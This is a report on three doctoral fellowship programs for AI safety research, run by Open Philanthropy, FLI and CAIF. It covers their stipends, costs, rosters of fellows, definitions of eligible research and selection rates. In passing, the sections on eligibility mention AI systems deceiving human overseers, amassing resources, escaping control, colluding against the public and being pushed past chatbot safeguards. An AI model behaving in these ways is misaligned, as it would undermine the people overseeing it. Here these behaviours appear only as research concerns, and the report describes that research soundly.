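# Doctoral fellowships for AI safety research and the careers of their recipients

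## What the fellowships are, what they paid and who received them

Doctoral fellowships for AI safety research fund PhD students who study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Private funders have offered them since 2018. There are three main programs. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy ran the Open Phil AI Fellowship from 2018 to 2022. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety in 2021. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) announced the first recipients of its Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship in January 2025. Together, the three programs have named 83 fellows in yearly classes.

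At their most generous, all three programs offered a yearly living stipend of up to $40,000, plus tuition if the student needed it. As of December 2026, none of them is accepting new applications for that package. Open Philanthropy has not selected a class of fellows since 2022, FLI has paused its program, and CAIF is taking applications for a much smaller award.

### How students pay for a doctorate in machine learning

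In the United States, a PhD student in machine learning normally pays no tuition and receives a stipend. The money tends to come from the supervisor's research grant, from teaching for the department, or from a fellowship that a government agency, company or charity awards directly to the student. Many students use more than one of these sources during their degree. In Britain, students more often depend on a studentship from the university or a research council, while Swiss and German universities commonly hire doctoral students as salaried staff.

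How PhD students are funded affects their research. If a supervisor has promised a funder a better vision system for robots, the students on that grant need to work on robot vision. Teaching doesn't restrict a student's topic, but it takes time away from research. Company fellowships also favor certain topics. Chanak's *NVIDIA Awards up to $60,000 Research Fellowships to PhD Students* reports that the company gave ten students up to $60,000 each for research relevant to its technologies, with a summer internship before the fellowship year. In *Career development and transition funding*, which describes its current grants to individuals, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) says it may support graduate students whose existing funding restricts their research focus or requires them to teach.

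A student with independent funding can choose a topic that no grant in the department covers, and can spend less time teaching and more on research. The student also has more supervisors to choose from, since a professor without a grant for safety work can still take on a student who costs the group almost nothing. This mattered most in the early years, when few professors had grants for AI safety.

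The freedom is limited because fellows still need a supervisor who will agree to the topic, and still have to publish work that examiners and later employers respect. Research allowances of about $10,000 also cover little of the cost of training large models, so fellows who want to run big experiments depend on their group's computers or a company's.

### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, named its first seven fellows in May 2018. According to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, the funder wanted to support a small group of promising researchers and build a community among them, with gatherings once or twice a year. It chose fellows for their academic strength and their interest in the long-term effects of AI, and left the research agenda to them.

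The terms hardly changed over the program's life. From selection through the fifth year of the PhD, Open Philanthropy covered a fellow's tuition and fees and paid a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research costs each year. Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, an entry in a university funding directory, lists these amounts for the 2019 round. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) lists the same amounts and adds that full-time students in any country could apply with any research topic in AI. The last call for applications, Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (October 2021), offered the same yearly amounts for up to five years and added the possibility of renewal afterwards.

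Not counting tuition, a student who won the award before starting a PhD could therefore expect $250,000 over five years, and one who won it in the second year could expect $150,000 over about three. Open Philanthropy took both kinds of student, which partly explains why the average cost of a fellow varied so much from class to class. The totals below come from Open Philanthropy's list of grants, and each average is the total divided by the number of fellows named.

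| Class | Fellows named | Estimated total over five years | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |
| All classes | 41 | $8,710,000 | $212,000 |

Several of the 2018 fellows were well into their degrees. Aditi Raghunathan was a second-year student at Stanford, and Noam Brown at Carnegie Mellon had already built Libratus, the first AI system to beat top human players at no-limit poker. Only Michael Janner had not started yet. Three of the seven studied in Europe, where tuition is often lower.

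The low average for 2022 has a different cause. Five of that year's eleven fellows also won FLI's fellowship, and the two funders split the cost of those five equally, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*. If each of the five counts as half a fellow, Open Philanthropy paid for 8.5 fellows at about $216,000 each, close to the average for the whole program.

These totals are what Open Philanthropy expected to spend. It called them estimates because tuition and exchange rates would change, and it revised at least two. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, a notice from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, lists $1,135,000 for the first class, $110,000 less than the later figure. The 2021 revision was larger. Good Ventures reported five fellows and $1.3 million, while Open Philanthropy reports four fellows and $1.0 million but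 lists five names. Most likely, one person gave up the award, and Open Philanthropy corrected the number of fellows and the total but not the list. It does not say who that person was.

Some fellows had other support when they won. Lydia T. Liu, profiled in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, also held a Microsoft fellowship, and Clare Lyle, chosen a year later, was at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. The rules allowed this, and in the 2021 call Bergal invited students who already had funding to apply if the mission and the community appealed to them. For such students, the money may have mattered less than the company of other fellows and the award's value as a signal.

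Open Philanthropy named the last class in April 2022. One member, Cassidy Laidlaw of Berkeley, deferred the fellowship until 2023. Open Philanthropy named no new class that year and gives no reason in its grant records for stopping. Its existing commitments continued. Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein were about to begin their doctorates in 2022, so five years of support would last into 2027 if they stayed enrolled.

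Coefficient Giving now offers the program of individual grants mentioned above instead. These can pay for a PhD, a master's degree, an unpaid internship or a few months of private study. Applications are open all year, proposals are limited to 250 words, and the funder aims to decide within six weeks. It has reversed its attitude to other funding. It now looks for cases where its money would make a difference, and warns that it may refuse strong applicants who have equivalent support from elsewhere. One recipient, Cecil Abungu, used a grant for a doctorate on law and AI at Cambridge, and said that without it he would probably have had to pay for the degree through other work.

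Applicants may find this a fair substitute for the old fellowship, but its results are harder to study because the individual grants don't form yearly cohorts. Coefficient Giving's description of the program profiles four past recipients, and only one of them, Abungu, used the money for a PhD.

Cost alone would not rule out reviving the fellowship. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from MATS, a mentored research program in which the funder's staff take part. All five classes of the fellowship together cost about 6 percent of that. The 2025 figure does not show how large the budget was in 2022 or 2023, when the decision to end the fellowship must have been made.

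### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship

FLI is a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on the development of advanced AI and pays for research on its dangers. It opened its PhD fellowship in the autumn of 2021 for students who would start in 2022, alongside a fellowship for postdoctoral researchers. The PhD fellowship is named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. FLI runs the program with the Beneficial AI Foundation.

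The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) package resembles Open Philanthropy's. According to FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, fellows receive tuition and fees for five years (with a possible extension), a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 fund for travel, computing and other research expenses. FLI does not make clear whether the fund renews each year, as Open Philanthropy's did. Annual renewal would add $40,000 over five years. At launch, FLI said it would adjust the stipend to local conditions in other countries. FLI also attaches a condition on later jobs at AI companies.

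FLI's fellowship is designed for a narrower group of students than Open Philanthropy's. Applicants must either plan to work on AI existential safety or already be PhD students who would have no other funding for such work. FLI uses the term for research on how AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, and how to prevent it. Before the degree begins, FLI refunds shortlisted applicants' fees for applying to up to five PhD programs, and in the first round it also invited them to an information session on research groups that would suit them. A funder can more easily influence where students study, and under whom, at this stage than when they are two years into a doctorate.

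The first class, in 2022, had eight members. Later ones have been small, with two or three people a year.

The program's future is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set a deadline of 21 November 2025 for the 2026 class and has since named three people to it. It then announced that it would take no applications in the autumn of 2026. In *Fellowships*, a notice that also covers the postdoctoral and governance awards, FLI calls this a pause to reflect on the program and reassess its direction, and gives no date for a decision. The notice, still up in late November 2026, concerns new applications, and FLI has announced no change for people who already hold the award.

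The Future of Life Institute also funds the *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, which carry the same benefits and have gone to five people, three in 2025 and two in 2026. The counts here leave them out because the fellows study relations between the two governments, and their publications and careers would not compare well with those of machine learning researchers.

### The Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship

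CAIF is a British charity that supports research on cooperation and conflict among AI systems, or between AI systems and people. It has run two complete rounds of its fellowship and opened a third, offering less money for living costs each time.

In the first round, with a deadline in October 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) offered every fellow up to $40,000 a year for living expenses. It also offered tuition if the student had to pay it, but not fees that a university or supervisor would normally cover. The $40,000 was a cap on the student's income from all sources, so a fellow with a $25,000 university stipend would get $15,000 from CAIF, and one who already had $40,000 would get no living money but could still use the other benefits. This spreads a small budget further than equal grants would, but it means readers can't work out from the published terms what any one fellow received.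 The terms are also inconsistent about duration, promising yearly renewal for the length of the PhD in one place and setting a maximum of three years in another.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) introduced its first class of sixteen fellows in *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. A second class of fourteen followed in February 2026. By then CAIF had reduced the standard award to yearly budgets for conferences, computing, wellbeing and productivity, along with travel to its events and help finding collaborators. Only a smaller group, the CAIF Scholars, received money for living costs. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* says they ranked in the top 1 percent of applicants, which would be two or three people out of 240 applications. Scholars could receive up to $40,000 a year for up to three years.

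The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF)'s *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* does not cover tuition or living stipends. Fellows will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 a year for wellbeing and productivity (such as exercise or software), small grants for equipment, and travel to some of the foundation's events. The award lasts one year, and fellows can apply to extend it as long as their research stays on cooperative AI and CAIF has the funds. Applications for this round, the third, are open until 20 December 2026, and CAIF hopes to announce its decisions by the end of January.

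The two fixed budgets total $7,600, about a fifth of the old maximum for living costs alone. An award of that size helps a student who already has a funded place, but it cannot free anyone from relying on a supervisor's grant or from teaching. Applicants who need money to live on have to find it elsewhere first. Being a "Cooperative AI PhD Fellow" therefore means receiving rather different support in 2025 and in 2027, and a comparison of results between classes would have to allow for that.

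### The roster

Any count of fellows' publications or employers requires a fixed list of fellows. Adding up the programs' own lists overcounts the fellows because some people appear twice.

Open Philanthropy names 41 fellows, including all five from 2021. This report counts anyone who was awarded a fellowship as a fellow, even if they later declined the money or left the PhD. An August 2026 version of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Technical PhD Fellowships* listed fifteen fellows, including the five whose costs Open Philanthropy shared in 2022, who were Chen, Jenner, Treutlein, Usman Anwar and Zhijing Jin. (Open Philanthropy calls these five postdoctoral fellows of FLI, evidently by mistake, since FLI lists them all under the PhD program.) The two programs therefore had 51 different fellows (41 + 15 − 5).

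By October 2026 FLI had added its newest class, which brought the total to 53. The 2026 class consists of Joie Zhang at the University of Washington and Lisa Thiergart and Yawen Duan at Oxford. Duan was already on the August list, in the class of 2023 at Cambridge, and so does not add to the total. FLI does not explain the change, but Duan may have postponed the doctorate or started again. The table uses the October list.

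None of CAIF's thirty fellows appears on the other two lists, so the three programs together come to 83 people.

| Program and class | Number | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Open Phil 2018 | 7 | Felix Berkenkamp, Noam Brown, Ruth Fong, Jon Gauthier, Michael Janner, Chris Maddison, Aditi Raghunathan |
| Open Phil 2019 | 8 | Julius Adebayo, Aidan Gomez, Andrew Ilyas, Pratyusha Kalluri, Siddharth Karamcheti, Lydia T. Liu, Smitha Milli, Max Simchowitz |
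| Open Phil 2020 | 10 | Dami Choi, Cody Coleman, Frances Ding, Stanislav Fort, Peter Henderson, Dan Hendrycks, Leqi Liu, Clare Lyle, Ethan Perez, Alex Tamkin |
| Open Phil 2021 | 5 | Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Meena Jagadeesan, Jesse Mu, Tan Zhi-Xuan |
| Open Phil 2022, without FLI | 6 | Maksym Andriushchenko, Adam Gleave, Qian Huang, Daniel Kunin, Cassidy Laidlaw, Lauro Langosco |
| Open Phil and FLI jointly, 2022 | 5 | Usman Anwar, Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Zhijing Jin, Johannes Treutlein |
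| FLI 2022, without Open Phil | 3 | Stephen Casper, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan |
| FLI 2023 | 2 | Caspar Oesterheld, Kayo Yin |
| FLI 2024 | 2 | Luke Bailey, Angira Sharma |
| FLI 2025 | 2 | Samyak Jain, Jared Moore |
| FLI 2026 | 3 | Yawen Duan, Lisa Thiergart, Joie Zhang |
| CAIF 2025 | 16 | Marwa Abdulhai, Karim Abdel Sadek, Mark Bedaywi, Ratip Emin Berker, Carter Blair, Zora Che, Daphne Cornelisse, Hannah Erlebach, Claude Formanek, Rachel Freedman, Julia Karbing, Niklas Lauffer, Sumeet Ramesh Motwani, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Chandler Smith, Emanuel Tewolde |
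| CAIF 2026 | 14 | Akash Agrawal, Matīss Apinis, Joshua Ashkinaze, Joseph Bejjani, Shashank Reddy Chirra, Kiriaki Fragkia, Alistair Letcher, Aashiq Muhamed, Jennifer Za Nzambi, Tianyi Qiu, Prerna Ravi, Michelle Si, Annie Ulichney, Dhara Yu |

Going by the affiliations that the funders list, 41 of the 53 Open Philanthropy and FLI fellows were at four universities, with 16 at Berkeley, 13 at Stanford, 7 at Oxford and 5 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Graduates of those departments tend to do well regardless of who funds them.

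CAIF's fellows are somewhat more spread out. Berkeley again has the most, with six of the thirty, but the list also includes the universities of Cape Town, Maryland and Michigan. The fellows are also at an earlier stage. When CAIF announced their awards, at least seven described themselves as undergraduates, master's students or researchers outside any doctoral program. In the first round, CAIF made payment conditional on enrollment, so some people on its list may never have started a PhD.

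## Deciding what counts as safety research and whom to fund

Researchers do not agree on where AI safety ends and ordinary machine learning begins. A student who studies why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar photographs could fairly call the work safety research, basic science or product improvement. A funder of safety research therefore needs a rule for deciding what counts. Open Philanthropy mostly judged the applicant. FLI judges the research topic, and CAIF asks whether the student will work on problems that arise when several agents interact.

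### Open Philanthropy chose people

Open Philanthropy gave the same four reasons for choosing its fellows in every class from 2018 to 2022: academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in focusing their research on AI's long-term, large-scale impacts. Any elite doctoral fellowship might look for the first three. Only the fourth pointed toward safety, and a student could have that interest without a research plan. Fellows received a "broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable, discuss it with like-minded students and professors, and act on their conclusions. The 2020 call, which UCSB GradPost reprinted, described the interest as a wish to make good outcomes from "transformative AI" more likely. Open Philanthropy uses that term for AI that changes civilization as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

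On a page for applicants, Open Philanthropy listed example research topics centered on AI alignment, which it defined as the problem of creating systems that robustly try to do what their designers intended, even when the systems become much more capable than the designers. It looked for topics by imagining that developers would build very powerful AI with the methods in common use, and asking how that AI might fail to be aligned. Machine learning researchers, including its advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, suggested examples.

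Many of the topics concerned reward learning, in which a system learns a goal that is too complex to write down. Open Philanthropy gave the example that a system told to maximize the money in a bank account might commit crimes to do it. Other topics concerned reliability, meaning good performance on inputs unlike the training data, including inputs designed by an adversary. A third group concerned interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which could help people predict its failures and supervise it. Open Philanthropy stressed that the list was incomplete, encouraged applications on other topics, and expected fellows to find promising directions it had missed.

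In 2018 there was a good argument for choosing students by ability rather than research topic. Safety researchers were mostly thinking about systems that nobody had built, and a funder with a strict list of topics could have tied students for five years to problems that newer methods soon made irrelevant. Strong researchers can change direction as the technology changes. Some of them would never have applied to a program for declared safety researchers, and any who become professors can bring their own students to the subject. The funder also needs less expertise, because it can judge a student's ability from grades, papers and recommendation letters without deciding which research agenda is right.

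Open Philanthropy supported students who were already committed through separate grants. In 2018 it recommended about $159,000 in scholarships for two AI researchers' degrees. It described the scholarships as part of an effort to grow the field of technical AI safety by supporting early-career researchers who were "value-aligned", meaning that they shared its outlook. It set no such condition when it announced the fellowship's first class.

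A funder risks paying for years of excellent research that has nothing to do with safety. Applicants can easily profess an interest in long-term impacts, and under a broad mandate the funder has little ground for complaint if that interest fades. Some fellows were already working far from the example topics when they won. Open Philanthropy described Cody Coleman, chosen in 2020, as trying to democratize machine learning by reducing the cost of producing state-of-the-art models. A year later it wrote that Jared Quincy Davis was motivated by the potential of AI to accelerate technological progress. Their applications may have contained good reasons to expect such work to make AI safer. But cheaper and more widely useful AI could also bring forward the risks that worried the funder, and the four criteria did not require the selectors to weigh that.

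### FLI chose topics

The Future of Life Institute defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for example by causing human extinction. Research counts as AI existential safety if it analyzes the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe, and which types of research could minimize the risk. Technical research also counts if its success could help reduce the existential risk from highly impactful AI to extremely low levels.

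In the analytical work, a student may list technical problems and argue that solving them would reduce existential risk, or argue that an existing list is misguided. FLI also accepts work that specifies which properties of an AI system make a catastrophe much more or less likely and provides ways to measure them.

FLI's examples of technical research include giving AI systems objectives that do not encourage them to deceive human overseers or amass resources, and protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks. Students may also build benchmarks for problems that earlier analysis identified as important. FLI counts work on interpretability and verification, which are among the most popular subjects, only to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe in new situations. A tool would not qualify just because it explains a bank's loan decisions to its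 customers.

FLI names two kinds of research that do not automatically count:

- **Preventing non-existential catastrophes.** The examples are keeping autonomous vehicles from colliding, and stopping systems that predict reoffending from discriminating by race. FLI calls this work valuable but outside the scope of the fellowship.
- **Making AI more competent in general.** The examples are better generative modeling, and agents that can pursue objectives when they see only part of their environment.

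Either kind can still qualify if the student has a "coherent plan" for generalizing the work and applying it to existential risk.

A donor whose main concern is extinction has good reason to draw the line there. Carmakers need to prevent collisions and AI companies earn money from more capable models, so research on either has other sources of funding. Far fewer organizations will pay a student to study how a system that does not yet exist might escape human control. The definition also lets FLI and the student agree at the outset on what the money is for. If a supervisor later suggests a profitable but unrelated project, the fellow can point to the terms of the award.

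FLI may turn away useful work because nobody has called it safety research yet. Methods developed for one purpose are often used for another. A student might study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, only because they are a puzzle in image recognition. The same ideas could later help explain how attackers get around a chatbot's safeguards. The student would have to foresee that connection, or at least claim it, when applying.

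The "coherent plan" exception reduces this problem but rewards persuasive writing. If two students proposed identical experiments on generative models, FLI's rules would favor the one with the more convincing paragraph about extinction. An applicant who doubts that the work matters on that scale is at a disadvantage against one who has learned what reviewers like to read. Reviewers cannot check the argument against results, since nobody can measure how much a doctoral thesis lowers the chance of human extinction. Writing the plan is still useful, because a student who cannot describe any path from the experiment to a safer system may find that out before spending five years on the research.

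The British government pays for doctoral training under a very different definition. Its research funding body, UKRI, supports the Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence, which King's College London and Imperial College London lead. King's College London considers a system safe if its makers can give some assurance that it behaves correctly, and trusted if the average user can have confidence in it and its decisions. The center also specifies a family of methods. Its focus, according to its *PhD programme* page, is symbolic AI, which represents knowledge and behavior in an explicit language so that people can verify a model and guarantee that its solutions are correct.

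A student who proved that a scheduling program never books two operations into the same room would be doing safety research by the King's definition, but would struggle to write a plan that satisfied FLI. Someone testing whether a large language model deceives its overseers would satisfy FLI, which lists deception among its concerns, but would have difficulty meeting the King's definition because a neural network has no explicit rules for symbolic methods to verify. A second UKRI center trains students in safety assurance for autonomous systems, and the University of York's *UKRI AI SAINTS CDT* page presents it as the first British PhD program wholly dedicated to AI safety. Preventing collisions between driverless cars would be an obvious project there, but FLI gives it as an example of work outside its scope. Because programs define safety differently, applicants would benefit from reading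 a program's definition before relying on the word "safety" in its name.

### CAIF chose a problem area

The Cooperative AI Foundation funds work on what it calls multi-agent or cooperation problems involving AI. In its first call, it said these typically include several artificial agents, or several people and at least one artificial agent. For the 2027 round, the only typical case it mentions is several AI agents.

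CAIF believes that the most important failures of cooperation occur when agents have different objectives, so it rates research on teams that share a single goal low on impact. It generally won't consider work on aligning one AI system with one person, even though that involves two agents. It funds work on AI that helps others cooperate, but work on cooperation among people to build AI is not necessarily in scope.

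The *Technical and Methodological Guidelines* of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) focus on mixed-motive settings, where agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, when two companies' AI agents negotiate a contract, both want a deal but each wants better terms. CAIF tends to favor problems with more than two agents and experiments that test a hypothesis. It does not expect to fund methods that work only if someone controls how every agent is designed or trained, because self-interested parties would not accept that control. It has also turned down many proposals in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error alongside one another, because it doubted that the results would scale or apply more generally.

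Within this area, CAIF asks how important a proposal's results would be for society, whether the student can carry out the work, whether someone else would soon do something very similar anyway, and whether the research could cause harm, for example by helping to develop more dangerous systems. The foundation wants benefits on a very large scale, and in its first call it gave coordination between autonomous vehicles as an example of something too narrow. It was more interested in tools that help vast populations make collective decisions, and in ways to avoid the most severe conflicts involving AI systems, including military ones.

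One advantage of this approach is that reviewers can check how many agents a proposal involves and whether the agents' interests conflict, without first settling how likely AI is to cause extinction. Fellows who work on related problems can also use one another's methods, which makes the foundation's events and introductions more valuable. The area also covers a risk that would remain even if every company made its AI perfectly obedient to its own customers. Those systems could still get into destructive conflicts with one another, just as loyal lawyers can drag their clients through a ruinous lawsuit.

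A problem area can also attract people with different ideas about what is dangerous. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's introduction of its 2026 class, Alistair Letcher wrote that alignment between AI and humanity was less pressing than alignment between the owners of AI and everyone else. An applicant with that view might have struggled to write FLI's statement about existential risk.

But research can fall within this area without being safe or useful. An agent that negotiates better may also be better at deceiving a rival or at colluding with other agents against the public. CAIF's question about harm addresses this, but a student has only two pages to answer it and everything else. The area also excludes much of what other funders consider central, such as preventing a single powerful system from pursuing goals that nobody intended.

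Applicants can respond to the boundary by adding a second agent to the work they already wanted to do. Sometimes this really changes the subject of the research. Aashiq Muhamed, also in the 2026 class, studies the internal mechanisms of AI models and proposed to use that expertise to investigate how agents collude. In other cases the change may be superficial, and reviewers cannot always tell. Rachel Freedman, a 2025 fellow of the Cooperative AI Foundation, described using reward modeling, model evaluations and interpretability to make advanced AI beneficial, and none of those techniques requires several agents. Her proposal may have applied them to a cooperation problem, but outsiders cannot check because the foundation selected fellows on their proposals and published only their biographies.

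### Four fellows under three tests

The comparison below applies the rules to four fellows whom Open Philanthropy chose between 2018 and 2022, to show how much the rules differ. It uses only the short biographies that Open Philanthropy published, and ignores what the fellows did afterwards.

Noam Brown used computational game theory to build systems that reason strategically with incomplete information. His best-known result was the poker program Libratus, and he had won a best paper award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine learning conference. Open Philanthropy's description doesn't mention AI's long-term effects, so that part of its judgment must have rested on his application. FLI would probably have turned him down, because its example of general competence, agents that optimize objectives in partially observable environments, closely matches a poker program. Brown would have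 needed a plan connecting strategic reasoning to existential risk.

CAIF's test is harder to apply to him. Poker involves several agents with different objectives, but Libratus played a two-player game in which one side's gain was the other's loss, so the players had nothing to cooperate about. CAIF wants mixed motives and tends to favor more than two agents. Brown could have met its conditions by proposing to move from poker to negotiation, where bluffing matters but both sides can benefit from an agreement. The foundation would then have had to ask whether an AI that bluffs well in negotiations is a risk.

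Aidan Gomez worked on scaling individual neural networks toward trillions of parameters and hundreds of tasks. In its biography of him, Open Philanthropy added that he took a humanist stance on the applications of machine learning and their risks, which is the closest the biography comes to safety. FLI would have regarded scaling as general competence. Gomez might have argued that researchers need large models to study their dangers, but he would have had to show how his own work would help them do so. CAIF would have found even less that was relevant, since the biography concerns single networks. It does mention FOR.ai, a group Gomez led to bring academic and industrial researchers together, but CAIF distinguishes this kind of cooperation for AI from its own subject.

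**Lydia T. Liu** wanted to develop a theoretical foundation for machine learning algorithms that perform reliably and have positive long-term effects on society. She also studied how those effects are distributed across people in changing or interactive settings. Her interests match Open Philanthropy's criterion almost word for word, but "long-term" could refer to what happens to borrowers several years after a bank adopts a lending algorithm, or to the future of civilization after AI transforms it. FLI would have considered the effects on borrowers outside its scope, as it does racial bias in predicting reoffending. It would accept Liu's work only with an argument that the same theory could help control far more powerful systems.

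Liu is a borderline case for CAIF. The first call for proposals allowed work involving several people and one AI system, and people affected by an algorithm often have conflicting interests. A proposal about how a population and an algorithm adapt to each other might have qualified if it also addressed cooperation, but one about accuracy and fairness for individuals probably would not have.

Erik Jenner wanted to align AI with human values using techniques that could scale to arbitrarily powerful future systems. He had worked on reward learning at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, according to Open Philanthropy. His research easily fits FLI's definition, and FLI chose him that year. CAIF would probably have rejected the same work because it generally excludes research on aligning a single agent with a single human. Reward learning usually involves one system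 learning the wishes of one person, or of a group treated as one.

| Fellow | Open Philanthropy | FLI | CAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noam Brown | Chosen | No, unless a plan linked strategic reasoning to existential risk | Only if the proposal moved from poker to mixed-motive problems |
| Aidan Gomez | Chosen | No, unless a plan linked scaling to existential risk | No |
| Lydia T. Liu | Chosen | No, unless a plan extended the theory to far more powerful systems | Possible, depending on the proposal |
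| Erik Jenner | Chosen | Yes, and FLI did choose him | No, unless the work involved several agents with different interests |

Open Philanthropy's column is all positive because it supplied the sample, so the table doesn't show that its test was better. But the other programs' judgments differ greatly. Going by the biographies alone, FLI would clearly take one of the four and CAIF none. The fellow who most obviously works on safety in FLI's sense is a poor fit for CAIF, while the poker researcher comes closer to CAIF's subject than to FLI's. All four might have written different proposals for different funders, as students do in practice. Rejection by one program is therefore weak evidence about an applicant's chances at another.

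### The drift toward alignment

Open Philanthropy never changed its four stated criteria, but the kind of fellow it chose had changed by the end. A form of the word "align" appears in the biographies of ten of the 41 fellows, seven of whom were in the class of 2022. The table also shows how many biographies contain a form of "safe" and how many contain a form of "robust" or "reliable". The last column counts each biography once if it contains any of these words.

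| Class | Biographies | "Align" | "Safe" | "Robust" or "reliable" | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2019 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2020 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2021 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2022 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

Before 2022, only the biographies of Smitha Milli, Dan Hendrycks and Collin Burns contained a form of "align". The share rose to 64 percent in 2022, from 10 percent in the previous four classes combined, which is too large a change to be an accident of small classes. The word "safe" stayed rare throughout, so a search for "safety" instead of "alignment" would have shown no drift.

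Some of the increase comes from the five fellows whose costs Open Philanthropy shared with FLI. Four of their biographies contain a form of "align". But so do three of the six biographies of fellows whom Open Philanthropy funded alone, which is still much more than a tenth, so FLI's involvement cannot explain the whole change. Open Philanthropy does not say whether the two funders chose the five together or found out afterwards that they had picked the same people.

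Counting the biographies that use the word "align" is a crude way to measure what people study. The count includes Qian Huang because she wanted to align machine reasoning with human reasoning, which is a different problem from making powerful AI follow its designers' intentions. It leaves out Adam Gleave, who worked on value learning, and Johannes Treutlein, who wanted AI to remain safe as its capabilities grew. It also leaves out Leqi Liu in 2020, who tried to infer people's preferences from their behavior, and Tan Zhi-Xuan in 2021, who did the same for human goals and values.

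If these four count and Huang does not, the totals become 0 of 7, 1 of 8, 2 of 10, 2 of 5 and 8 of 11. The rise remains but starts earlier. Other readers could reasonably classify a few people differently. Ethan Perez, for example, chosen in 2020, wanted algorithms that could answer questions people cannot. Some safety researchers would see this as the problem of supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisors, but his biography describes it as a machine learning problem.

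The change could have several causes, and the biographies are not enough to distinguish them. The selectors may have come to prefer alignment researchers. More alignment students may have applied as the subject became established in university groups. Or students doing much the same work may have started to describe it in terms that had become fashionable. Open Philanthropy's topic page would have encouraged this change in wording, since any applicant who read it would have learned what the funder meant by alignment. This version of the page names Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, both founded in 2021, so it was written for the later rounds. Lauro Langosco's biography includes a very similar definition of the term.

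A researcher would need the rejected applications to decide between these explanations, and Open Philanthropy has not published them. An equal rise in the share of alignment proposals among winning and rejected applications would mean that the applicants had changed, while a rise only among the winning ones would mean that the selectors had changed.

The program kept some of its breadth. Daniel Kunin, in the class of 2022, used ideas from physics to explain how neural networks learn, with no stated application to alignment. The funder has since organized some of its grantmaking by topic. In a 2025 call for technical safety research, Coefficient Giving lists research areas, each with its own eligibility criteria and suggested projects, and advises researchers to start with those that interest them.

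### Applying and being chosen

Many people compete for these fellowships. Open Philanthropy reported the number of applicants for its first four classes, and CAIF has for both of its classes. Where a funder gave only a minimum number of applicants, the percentage in the table is a maximum.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Applicants per place | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Phil 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | 26 | 3.9% |
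| Open Phil 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | 22 | 4.6% |
| Open Phil 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | 38 | 2.6% |
| Open Phil 2021 | 397 | 5 | 79 | 1.3% |
| CAIF 2025 | 177 | 16 | 11 | 9.0% |
| CAIF 2026 | 240 | 14 | 17 | 5.8% |

Open Philanthropy gave no total for 2022, and FLI does not publish one alongside its list of fellows. The 2021 rate falls to 1.0 percent if only four people took up the award.

These percentages are a poor guide to which program had the stronger fellows. Open Philanthropy invited students from all of AI, and many may have applied because the money was good and the form was short. CAIF's narrower subject keeps most of those people away. With 79 applicants for each place, Open Philanthropy must have turned down many students whom it could not reliably tell apart from the winners, so a rejection should not persuade anyone that their research is weak.

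CAIF has described its process in the most detail. In the first round, applicants sent a CV, a two-page research proposal, two reference letters and answers to some short questions. Staff screened the applications, then gave those that passed a full review, with help from outside researchers where needed and a brief call in a few cases. Reviewers stayed anonymous. Applicants who failed the screening could expect little feedback, but CAIF promised to try to give at least a couple of sentences to those who reached the full review. For the 2027 round, CAIF still lists the CV, proposal and short answers, but not reference letters.

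Dropping recommendation letters saves applicants and their professors time, and removes an advantage for students who know famous people. It also makes the proposal matter more. A good two-page plan about AI collusion is much easier to write for someone who has spent months among safety researchers, and five of CAIF's thirty fellows mentioned in their biographies that they had been at MATS, the mentored research program. An equally able student at a university with nobody working on the subject would have to rely on papers and the foundation's guidelines to learn what reviewers expect.

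One of the first sixteen fellows, Chandler Smith, was a research engineer at CAIF when the foundation announced the award. Smith had relevant experience and may have been among the best candidates. But CAIF's staff took part in the assessments, and the foundation did not explain in its announcement how it handled a colleague's application. Any funder that allows its employees to apply should have outsiders decide on their applications, and should state publicly that it did so.

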